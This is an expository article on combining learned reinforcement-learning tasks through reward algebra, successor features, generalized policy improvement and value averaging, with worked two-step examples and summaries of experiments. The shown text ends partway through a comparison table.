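# Combining learned rewards and successor features to solve new mixtures of tasks

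## What it means to combine learned tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and whoever sets up the problem decides how to compute it. Most agents learn one task at a time. A robot arm might learn to push a block to the left side of a table and, in a separate round of training, to push it to the near side. Combining the two tasks means getting the arm to push the block into the near left corner, or to the left side but away from the near edge, using what it has already learned, with little or no further training.

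Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning generally needs millions of samples from the environment, and even a few tasks can be mixed in more ways than anyone could train for separately. Some methods combine the rewards of the learned tasks and then derive behaviour from the result, while others combine the learned behaviours directly.

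### Environments, tasks and policies

An environment consists of states, actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a reward function in a fixed environment, so two tasks differ only in what earns reward. Pushing the block left and pushing it near are two tasks. Pushing it left across a stickier table keeps the same goal but changes the dynamics.

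A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, both directions are worth the same everywhere, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best.

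The action value of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking a particular action and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting in s with action a, then following π]

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its action values, written Q⋆, satisfy Bellman's equation, Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state. Given Q⋆, an agent can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

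Many methods for combining tasks also assume that all the tasks draw on the same measured quantities. In driving these might be speed, distance to the car ahead and number of lane changes. These are the reward features φ(s, a), and a task is then a list of task weights w, one per feature:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Filos and colleagues call the features cumulants and the weights preferences. The assumption does not restrict a single task. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that one can always use the reward itself as the only feature, with a weight of 1. The assumption becomes restrictive when one list of features has to serve many tasks.

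### Learning from demonstrations

Many tasks have no specified reward, only a record of someone doing them well. Behaviour cloning uses this record to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, minimising −E[log π(a|s)] over the recorded state-action pairs, without inferring a reward. Murphy points out its best-known weakness, which is that the policy is trained on the recorded states, but its own actions determine which states it reaches when it runs. A policy that makes small errors on the recorded states can therefore make large ones in use.

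*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward. The inferred reward is not unique, because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

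People rarely act optimally, so most current methods assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α), with the sum over all actions a′

The temperature α sets how random the choices are. Murphy tabulates the same rule for two actions at a temperature of 1, with estimated rewards in place of Q. The better action has a probability of 0.88 if the estimates are 4 and 6, but only 0.55 if they are 4.9 and 5.1. An inference algorithm can therefore learn more from a soft-optimal demonstrator than from a perfect one, whose choices show only which action is best. The soft-optimal demonstrator's choice frequencies also show how much better that action is, because the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals their difference in value divided by α.

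### Three kinds of combination

"Do A and B" can mean at least three things, and each has its own mathematics.

A weighted sum of the rewards for tasks A and B trades one task off against the other, so a large enough gain on A makes up for any loss on B. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) write the new reward as bR_A + (1 − b)R_B, with b between 0 and 1. They give walking somewhere while juggling as an example of two things a body can do at once.

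A logical combination does not allow such compensation. It covers "A and B", "A or B" and "not A", and it suits tasks where the agent must reach one of several goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define all three operations on the rewards. The new reward is the larger of the two for "A or B" and the smaller for "A and B". For "not A", they add the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the set gives for that state and action, then subtract A's reward, so high rewards become low and low rewards become high. In their example, one task is to reach the left of a plane and another is to reach the bottom. The smaller of the two rewards is high only in the bottom left corner. The average, which earlier work had used to approximate "and", also gives a partial reward along the rest of the left side and the rest of the bottom, where the agent has completed only one of the two tasks.

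In a sequence, "A, then B", the order of events matters. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee from the kitchen and then go to an office. Arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot has the coffee, so a reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot express the task. Taking the sum, minimum or maximum of a kitchen reward and an office reward that each depend only on position does not help, because the result also depends only on position. The usual solution is to add a record of progress to the state. Hunt et al. and Nangue Tasse et al. both leave sequences aside and study behaviours that run concurrently.

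### A two-step example

A small example shows where combining tasks becomes difficult. Its world has two junctions, two reward features and no discounting. At the first junction, the agent can go left (L), right (R) or to the middle (M). L and R end the episode. M earns no reward itself and leads to a second junction, where the agent can choose l, r or m, each of which ends the episode. Task A rewards only the first feature and task B only the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An equal mixture of the two tasks has weights (0.5, 0.5).

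| Route | Features | Reward in task A | Reward in task B | Reward in the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M, then l | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| M, then r | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| M, then m | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best policy for task A takes L at the first junction. If the agent ever reaches the second junction, the policy takes l, which earns 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the next-best choice. Symmetrically, the best policy for task B takes R at the first junction and r at the second. For the equal mixture, the best route is M then m, which earns 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the next-best route. Neither single-task policy takes M at the first junction or m at the second.

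The middle route can be best even when the tasks have unequal weights. If task A has weight b and task B has weight 1 − b, L earns b, R earns 1 − b, and the middle route, M followed by m, earns 0.8 for any b. The middle route is best when b is between 0.2 and 0.8. It is also best for "A and B", which uses the smaller of the two rewards, because every other route scores 0 on one of the tasks. For "A or B", which uses the larger reward, L and R are better because each earns 1.

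The layout is a simplified version of a family of tasks that Hunt and colleagues designed to be "tricky". In several of them, one target gives a reward of (1, 0), another (0, 1) and a third (0.75, 0.75), so the best behaviour for the mixture resembles neither of the learned behaviours.

### Why a summed reward is not yet a behaviour

Combining task descriptions (rewards) is a separate operation from combining solutions (policies or action values). Filling in the last column of the table took only a few additions, and the result describes the new task completely. But it does not specify what the agent should do at the first junction, where M gives no reward and its value depends on later choices. With five routes, one can compare them all. In an environment with millions of states, the agent still has to solve the new task, and combining tasks was meant to avoid solving each mixture from scratch.

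A fixed policy's action value on the mixture is exactly b times its value on A plus 1 − b times its value on B, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Successor features, which predict how much of each reward feature a policy will collect, rely on this fact. Optimal values need not combine this way, because each comes from a different policy. In the example, M is worth 0.9 to an agent that is rewarded only for A and will turn l next, and 0.9 to an agent that is rewarded only for B and will turn r. The average is 0.9, but a single agent cannot turn both ways, so the most it can earn on the mixture after M is 0.8.

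*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for positive weights, the weighted sum of the optimal action values is an upper bound on the optimal action value for the combined task. In the example, the overestimate does no harm because M is the right choice anyway. But if m gave rewards of only (0.4, 0.4), the averaged value of M would still be 0.9, so an agent relying on it would choose M and then get at most 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would have got from L.

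Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), accept that adding action values generally gives wrong values, but show that the loss from using them is limited where the two policies largely agree. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent instead transforms the old action values in the same way as the rewards, then learns a correction for the error. This correction is the optimal value function of a further task, so the method still requires some learning.

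Logical combinations have a related problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that an ordinary action value for a goal-reaching task reflects only the nearest goal. If tasks A and B share a distant goal but each also has its own goal nearby, neither task's values contain information about the shared goal, which is the one an agent should reach for "A and B". *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) likewise defines the logical operators directly on rewards and treats standard value functions as insufficient for composing tasks.

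### The claim in four premises

The case for working with rewards goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Their argument was largely about changes in the environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a slight change, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) still use this argument to motivate *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but with the qualification that a reward can transfer "in principle". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) are more doubtful in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because different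 rewards can produce the same optimal policy.

Carrying an old task into a new environment is not the same as mixing two tasks in an old environment, and an argument for the one does not automatically cover the other. The claim that rewards combine in a way that policies do not needs four premises of its own:

1. A simple operation on rewards, such as a weighted sum or a minimum, expresses the new task that somebody intends.
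2. An agent can obtain good behaviour for the combined reward cheaply.
3. Rewards inferred from demonstrations are accurate enough to combine.
4. Policies do not combine as well as rewards do.

Premise 1 concerns what a combined task means. A person who asks for "left and down" may want the corner or may accept a compromise, and taking the minimum of the two learned rewards gives a different task from taking their average.

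Zero-shot performance is the strictest standard in use for "cheaply" in premise 2. Di Ventura and colleagues take it to mean that the agent does no further training, explicit planning or substantial computation once the new reward arrives. They admit that the last condition is vague. Searching through stored policies takes longer the more policies there are, and they do not specify when such a search stops being zero-shot.

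Premise 3 matters only when the rewards are learned from demonstrations rather than written by hand. It requires more than successful imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Researchers are nevertheless trying to recombine what they infer from demonstrations. *ConTraIRL* (2026) learns a reward for a combination of goal and dynamics that appears in no demonstration, using demonstrations that cover the goal and the dynamics separately.

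Premise 4 is a comparison, and it is fair only if both sides get the same demonstrations and computation. Robot policies that learn from demonstrations have trouble with new combinations. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), high success on demonstrated combinations of skills did not consistently carry over to undemonstrated ones, although a training method that made better use of the existing demonstrations improved the results. Those combinations followed a fixed order of operations, so they are closer to sequences than to weighted sums. If premise 4 is false, rewards may still combine well, but the ability to combine tasks would not be a reason to infer a reward.

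## Successor features and generalized policy improvement

A fixed policy's value on a mixture of tasks is the same mixture of its values on the separate tasks. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses this fact in a method for combining tasks. The agent keeps the policies it learned for earlier tasks, along with predictions of what each policy leads to. When a new task arrives, it uses these predictions to estimate each old policy's value under the new reward, then compares those values to choose its actions.

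### Valuing an old policy on a new task

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of reward features, R = w · φ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Substituting this into the definition of the action value gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[w · φ₀ + γ w · φ₁ + γ² w · φ₂ + …] = w · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The weights come outside the expectation because they stay the same from step to step. What remains inside depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the task. Barreto and colleagues call it the successor features of the policy, ψ^π(s, a), so that

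Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Each entry of ψ^π(s, a) is the expected discounted total of one reward feature when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An agent that has stored ψ^π can compute the value of π for any weighted mixture of these features with one multiplication per feature.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commuter who stops for coffee on the way to work. One route has a length of 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. With weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. When the commuter is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1, and the commuter can work out that the same route is now worth 2 without travelling it again.

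Successor features extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often, with discounting, a policy will visit each state. The two are essentially the same if there is one feature for every possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise. The weights then list the reward for every transition. Using a short list of features leaves much less to predict but limits the tasks the features can cover.

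### Learning the predictions and the weights

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of rewards:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

In the two-step example, M itself yields (0, 0), and the best policy for task A then turns l, so its successor features for M are (0, 0) + (0.9, 0) = (0.9, 0). The best policy for task B has successor features (0, 0.9) for M.

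Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, so any method that learns action values can also learn them. After each transition, the agent moves its estimate of ψ(s, a) a little towards φ + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy being evaluated would take in the next state. The transitions can come from a different policy, but they must include actions that the evaluated policy avoids. Otherwise, the agent's estimates for those actions, which it will need later, are guesses.

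The new task's weights are a separate and easier matter. If somebody asks for an equal mixture of two known tasks, the weights come with the request. If the agent only observes rewards, it can fit the weights by regression, choosing w to minimise the squared difference between each observed reward r and the prediction w · φ. An online version adjusts the weights after every step:

w ← w + α(r − w · φ)φ

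where α here is a small step size. With d features and a noise-free reward, d transitions are enough, provided their feature vectors are linearly independent. In the two-step world, an agent could try L once and R once, receive 0.5 each time, and conclude that the weights are (0.5, 0.5). It would then know the reward for m without having collected it. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, put the point more generally: if a new reward is close to a weighted sum of the rewards of solved tasks, linear regression can replace a reinforcement-learning problem.

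### The rule for choosing actions

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) turns these values into behaviour. Given stored policies π₁, …, πₙ, the agent values each of them on the new task and picks

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of max over i of Q^{πᵢ}(s, a)

The agent considers taking each action once and then following whichever stored policy does best from there. It repeats this comparison in every state, so it can switch policies from one state to the next.

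At the second junction of the two-step example, every action ends the episode, so both stored policies have the same successor features: (0.9, 0) for l, (0, 0.9) for r and (0.8, 0.8) for m. With weights (0.5, 0.5), l and r are each worth 0.45 and m is worth 0.8. GPI therefore chooses m, although the policy for A would choose l and the policy for B would choose r. This is possible because successor features cover every action in a state, including those the policy would not take. At the first junction, GPI still chooses L or R, for a value of 0.5, because neither stored policy would follow M with m. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) state in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that GPI policies in general need not be optimal.

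A single stored policy would have been enough to find m, but the commuting example needs more than one. With weights of −1.5 for distance and 1 each for coffee and food, the best plan is to visit café A, then café B, then the office, and none of the agent's three known routes does exactly this. From home, the most valuable known route goes directly to café A and then to the office. At café A the agent compares the routes again. The best continuation is now on another route, which reaches café A through a park and continues to café B, so the agent switches to it and ends up on the best path.

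### Why the new policy is at least as good as every old one

The GPI theorem states that Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) for every stored policy πᵢ, every state and every action, provided the stored values are exact. The proof is short. Let Q_max(s, a) be the largest of the stored policies' values for a in s. In the next state s′, the GPI policy takes the action with the largest Q_max, so

Q_max(s′, π(s′)) ≥ Q_max(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ≥ Q^{πᵢ}(s′, πᵢ(s′))

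Multiplying by γ, adding the immediate reward and taking expectations gives

E[R + γQ_max(s′, π(s′))] ≥ E[R + γQ^{πᵢ}(s′, πᵢ(s′))] = Q^{πᵢ}(s, a)

This holds for every i, so the left side is at least Q_max(s, a). One can now apply the same inequality to the Q_max on the left, and then again to the result:

Q_max(s, a) ≤ E[R₀ + γQ_max(s₁, π(s₁))] ≤ E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²Q_max(s₂, π(s₂))] ≤ …

Each repetition replaces one more step of estimated value with the reward that the GPI policy collects. The remaining estimate is multiplied by higher and higher powers of γ, so it vanishes in the limit and the right side becomes Q^π(s, a).

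The argument holds for any stored policies, regardless of how good they are or which tasks they came from. If one of them is best in every state, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement, which acts greedily on a single policy's values. Having several policies helps when different ones are best in different states.

In practice, agents can only estimate the values. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the new policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. With γ = 0.95 this bound is 40ε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the error grows. Taking a maximum also favours policies whose values the agent overestimates. In their navigation experiments, they countered this by continuing to update the successor features of whichever policy had the highest estimated value.

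### How far the new policy can fall short of the best

Being no worse than the old policies means little if all of them are bad at the new task. A further theorem compares the GPI policy with the optimal one. If the new task has weights w and the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights w₁, …, wₙ, then

Q⋆(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. The bound is small when the agent has already solved a similar task.

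Changing the weights from wⱼ to w changes the reward on any step by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖. Over infinitely many discounted steps, the value of any policy therefore changes by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. The old optimal policy can lose this much value when the task changes, and the best achievable value can rise by the same amount, which is why the bound has a factor of 2. GPI does at least as well as the old policy, apart from estimation error, so the same bound applies to it up to that error.

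This proof uses only the nearest stored policy. An agent that ignored GPI and ran the policy for the most similar old task would satisfy the same bound, so the theorem does not measure the gain from combining policies. The bound is also loose. In the two-step world, the longest feature vector is (0.8, 0.8), with a length of about 1.13, and the distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either stored task is about 0.71. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows a shortfall of 32, although no route earns more than 1. For the bound to fall below 0.1, a stored task's weights would have to be within about 0.002 of the new ones.

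The bound is more useful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest learning tasks whose weights cover the likely range, so that every new task is close to one already learned. An agent with limited memory could add a policy only when the new task's weights are far from all the stored ones, or overwrite the nearest policy when the memory is full.

### What the agent has to store

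Successor features and GPI can each be used without the other. Successor features are one way to evaluate a policy on many tasks, an operation that Barreto and colleagues later named generalized policy evaluation. GPI only needs the resulting values, which an agent could also obtain by simulating each policy in a model of the environment, or by running each one on the new task and measuring its return. That would be slow. Successor features make GPI practical by replacing this work with a multiplication.

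An agent can also use successor features without GPI, for example as a starting point for learning a new task. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that this made learning significantly faster, but also that the learned representation depends on the policy for which the agent learned it. If the new task calls for very different behaviour, the old predictions will be wrong.

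The agent must store successor features as well as the learned reward functions. Each set of successor features belongs to a particular policy, and an agent that had only the rewards for tasks A and B could add them but would have no policies to evaluate under the summed reward. With n stored policies, k actions and d features, the agent keeps n × k × d predictions for each state and uses all of that state's predictions at each decision. Di Ventura and colleagues treat this kind of search as a borderline case of zero-shot performance.

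GPI combines policies by comparing them under the combined reward, which complicates the claim that rewards combine and policies do not. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the learned rewards are sufficient but the learned policies are not. Each learned task penalises picking up one type of object. Weighted sums of these rewards, with negative weights allowed, can express every task that assigns a fixed reward or penalty to each type of object, including tasks that reward collecting them. But standing still is optimal for all the learned tasks, so the stored policies never collect anything, and GPI has almost no useful behaviour to choose from. The paper describes which set of policies would be good for every task as an open question.

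### Navigation and a simulated arm

The 2016 paper tested the method on a sequence of 250 navigation tasks. The agent moved through four rooms that held 12 objects of three classes. Picking up an object gave a reward between −1 and 1 that depended on its class. Reaching the goal region in the farthest room always gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each task lasted 20,000 steps and had new, randomly drawn rewards for the three classes, so nearly every task was a new mixture of the same four features.

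The experiment compared three methods, each over 30 runs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, started from scratch on every task. Probabilistic policy reuse kept all its old policies. At the start of each episode it picked one of them, and was more likely to pick a policy that had scored well on the current task. It then mixed that policy's actions with those of the policy it was learning. The third method used successor features and generalized policy improvement (GPI). Policy reuse earned about twice as much reward per task as Q-learning, and the successor-feature agents earned more than twice as much as policy reuse.

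The most informative comparison is with policy reuse, which also had a library of old policies. Policy reuse evaluated each policy as a whole by running it, while GPI compared individual actions using values calculated for the new reward. The result suggests that a library of policies is considerably more useful when the reward is expressed in known features. The experiment did not measure zero-shot performance, because all the agents kept learning during each task. The agents also received a signal whenever the task changed, and there was no limit on the number of stored policies.

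One version of the agent learned its own features from data that Q-learning collected during the first 20 tasks. It reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave a denser training signal, whereas the exact features were zero except at objects and the goal.

In the other environment, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets, and the agents trained on only four of them. The experimenters scaled the scores so that 0 was the average for an untrained agent and 1 was the average for DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, after it learned each task separately. On the four training targets, the successor-feature agent quickly came close to the best achievable return. While it practised one target, its performance also improved on all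 the others, including the eight for which it had no policy.

The features in this experiment were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the agent was predicting its distance to the test targets while it trained on the others. Each test task put all its weight on a single feature. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new goals but gives less evidence about mixing two old ones.

### Three-dimensional rooms

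The 2018 paper used the rewards of the learned tasks as the features, so the features did not have to be written by hand. If those rewards are weighted sums of some hidden features, and the tasks include as many linearly independent weight vectors as there are hidden features, then the hidden features are themselves weighted sums of the rewards. Any task reward that the hidden features can express is therefore also a weighted sum of the learned rewards. With rewards as features, each policy's successor features are its ordinary action values on each of the learned tasks, so four tasks and four policies give 16 action-value functions.

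The change also made training more stable. An agent that learns features and successor features at the same time must predict totals of features that keep changing, which Barreto and colleagues found unstable in practice. Rewards are observable, so the agent can learn to predict their totals directly.

The test environment was a room with five objects of each of four types: televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw only an 84 × 84 first-person image, and each episode lasted a minute. Each task assigned a reward to each object type. After training on a small set of base tasks with no negative rewards, the agent faced new tasks, some with negative rewards. In one variant, it only fitted the four reward weights and applied GPI. The three comparison agents learned action values for each new task by reinforcement learning. One kept the image-processing part of the network from the base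 tasks unchanged, another continued to train it, and the third started from scratch.

The variant that only fitted weights performed well almost immediately, even on tasks with negative weights, although it had never practised avoiding anything. On some tasks the comparison agents eventually matched or overtook it. Another variant used GPI to collect experience while learning a dedicated policy for the new task, and it beat the other methods on almost all the tasks. The environment took hundreds of millions of steps to solve, so the preparation is worthwhile only if the agent will face many mixtures.

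The same paper extends the shortfall bound to rewards that no weighted sum of the features can match. Let r be the true reward, r̂ its approximation by a weighted sum, and rⱼ the reward of learned task j. The shortfall is then at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (‖r − r̂‖ + min over j of ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖·‖ now stands for the largest difference over all states and actions. The added term is the misfit of the features. As a test, the experimenters retrained the agent on base tasks that always gave the third and fourth object types the same price, and then used tasks in which those prices differed. Performance dropped in some cases, but in general the effect was not strong.

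### Two policies on a grid

The 2020 work used a much simpler world, which shows more clearly what GPI can do with only two policies. Ten objects, each either coffee or food, lay on a 10 × 10 grid, and a new one appeared at random whenever the agent picked one up. The agent learned one policy that sought coffee and another that sought food. The experimenters then varied the weights on coffee and food from strongly positive to strongly negative.

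For the task of seeking coffee while avoiding food, GPI gave a reasonable policy immediately, although neither stored policy had learned to avoid an object. GPI could still avoid food because the coffee-seeking policy's successor features predict the food along each path to coffee. If one path crosses food and another goes around it, the negative weight on food makes the first path less valuable. Q-learning, which had to learn the task separately, started far below GPI but eventually overtook it.

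Barreto and colleagues also report that a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions and could then use GPI to walk in any direction. In all these settings, a good mixture is made up largely of pieces of the stored behaviours, such as the next few steps towards an object.

### One network for many policies

Storing a separate set of successor features for each policy takes more memory as the library grows. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2019), Borsa, Barreto and colleagues instead train one neural network that takes a state, an action and a list of task weights z, and predicts the successor features of the policy suited to z. At test time, the agent chooses several values of z, uses the network to predict successor features for each, and applies GPI to them with the new task's weights w.

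If the only z is w, the agent relies entirely on the network to generalise to the new task. If the z values are the weights of the training tasks, the method is the original GPI with shared storage. Including both lets the agent use the network's policy for w wherever its estimated value is higher than those of the training policies. The GPI theorem still applies, but ε now includes the network's error on policies it was not trained on. Forward-backward representations extend this idea by also learning the features, before any task is specified.

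### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Many combinations that people ask for, such as "A and B" defined as the smaller of two rewards, are not weighted sums. The simplest remedy, which Di Ventura and colleagues describe, is to use the weights that fit the reward best on average. For the five rewarded outcomes of the two-step example, least squares approximates the smaller of the two features with weights of about (0.21, 0.21). This gives m a value of 0.33 instead of 0.8, and l a value of 0.19 instead of 0. The ranking happens to remain correct here, but in a longer task errors of this size could easily change which action looks best.

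Successor feature representations, which Reinke and Alameda-Pineda introduced, remove the restriction by storing more. As Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent no longer predicts the discounted total of each feature. It predicts, for every possible feature vector φ, the discounted probability of encountering that vector:

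ξ^π(s, a, φ) = Σ over k of γᵏ P(the feature vector k steps later is φ)

The action value for any reward that depends only on the features is then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ over φ of ξ^π(s, a, φ) R(φ)

At the second junction, ξ puts all its weight on the vector (0.8, 0.8) for m and on (0.9, 0) for l. If R is the smaller of the two features, the values of m and l are exactly 0.8 and 0. GPI still works because its proof does not rely on linearity.

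ξ needs more memory than successor features. With ten binary features, successor features take ten values per state and action, while ξ needs an entry for each feature vector that can occur, up to 1,024. The reward must also depend only on the features of a single step, so tasks such as "A, then B" still need a record of progress in the state or among the features.

### Making the training more reliable

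All the guarantees above depend on ε, which is not guaranteed to be small with neural networks. The usual training rule moves the estimate ψ(s, a) towards the target φ + γψ(s′, a′) and treats the target as fixed, although it depends on the same network parameters. This semi-gradient method can oscillate or diverge with neural networks. Shrirao and colleagues instead minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, accounting for how the parameters affect both. They apply this to ξ, so their method also covers non-linear rewards.

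The full gradient is known to be biased when the environment is random, because the squared difference for a single observed next state includes the natural variation of the target. Training therefore partly penalises randomness that no prediction could remove. Averaging the target over N next states sampled from the same state and action divides this bias by N. These samples are easy to get in a simulator, but a robot would have to return to exactly the same situation N times.

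Shrirao and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the parameters converge to stationary points of an explicit error measure, provided GPI has no ties between actions or policies at those points. A stationary point can still have a large error, so the theorem does not guarantee the small ε that GPI needs. It also applies to versions of the algorithm that draw tasks at random and are given the rewards, while the main experiments used a version that learns tasks one after another. In those experiments, the full-gradient method had lower Bellman errors than the semi-gradient methods and the highest final return in all five test environments.

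## Mixtures that need behaviour no stored policy shows

In the two-step example, generalized policy improvement (GPI) misses the best route for an equal mixture, which is M then m. It assigns M a value of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for L and R, because neither stored policy would follow M with m. The best route departs from both stored policies twice in a row, and GPI considers only one departure at a time.

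The agent could find this route by learning successor features for the GPI policy itself, which would show that M is worth 0.8, and then applying GPI again. But each new mixture would need another round of learning, and a route with more departures could need more rounds.

### Averaging the optimal values

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses a different estimate. The agent learns the optimal action values for each task separately. For an equal mixture it averages them, and for unequal weights it takes

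Q_b(s, a) = b Q_A(s, a) + (1 − b) Q_B(s, a)

In the two-step example, this gives M a value of 0.9, so the agent takes it, then takes m and earns 0.8.

Hunt and colleagues call the rule "compositional optimism" because it is correct only if the agent can get the best return on both tasks at once. The optimism lowers the agent's return when the compromise is poor. If m has features of (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.8, 0.8), the agent still takes M and earns at most 0.45, while GPI takes L or R and earns 0.5, now the best possible return.

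Haarnoja and colleagues apply the rule to agents that maximise reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. The best policy for this objective is the soft-optimal one with temperature α, so the policy for task A sometimes takes m even though l is slightly better. Averaging soft action values amounts to multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling, which favours actions that both policies are fairly likely to take.

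This leads to a bound on the error. At each state, the Rényi divergence of order ½ measures how little the two policies overlap:

D = −2 log Σ √(π_A(a|s) π_B(a|s)), with the sum over all actions a

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. For α = 1, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average exceeds the true value by at most the largest discounted sum of these divergences along any path. They also bound the loss from acting on the averages, but concede that this second bound is probably loose. It is also uninformative for two deterministic policies that choose different actions, because their divergence is infinite.

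In a simulated test, an arm pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position in some tasks and to a given vertical position in another. Averaging the values of a horizontal task and the vertical task gave a policy for pushing the cylinder to a particular point on the table. For three such points, this policy left the cylinder at average distances of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the goal. Policies trained directly on the combined tasks left it at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18, so averaging did about as well without any new experience. Averaging also worked reasonably well with DDPG, although DDPG learns deterministic policies, which the bound does not cover.

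They then tested a real Sawyer robot arm, which had learned to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to move towards the target block while avoiding an obstacle. Each policy had ten attempts with the obstacle present. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy stacked them in 30% of attempts but hit the obstacle every time. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in every attempt.

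In both experiments the two tasks were largely compatible. A cylinder can be at the right horizontal and vertical positions at once, and an arm can usually reach a block by a path that avoids an obstacle. Averaging should work in these conditions, so the results give little evidence of how well it works when tasks conflict.

### When GPI and averaging both fail

Hunt and colleagues compared the two rules on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent moves diagonally. They used three pairs of tasks, each mixed equally:

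| Pair of tasks | Best behaviour for the mixture | GPI | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Commit to one side | Does well | Fails to commit to either side |
| Left and up | Go to the shared corner | Does not consistently earn both rewards | Does well |
| "Tricky" pair | Go to the corner opposite the one that both policies seek | Does badly | Does badly |

In the tricky pair, the two tasks' highest rewards are close together in one corner but do not overlap. The opposite corner gives a lower reward for both tasks at once. Both single-task policies head for the first corner, and because they agree on the way there, that corner also looks good for the mixture.

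A small change to the two-step world gives the same result. Let m have features of (0.1, 0.1), and add a fourth action, N, at the first junction. N leads to a third junction, where the agent can end the episode with features of (0.85, 0), (0, 0.85) or (0.8, 0.8). The values for the equal mixture are then:

| First action | Value under GPI | Averaged value | Value with the best continuation |
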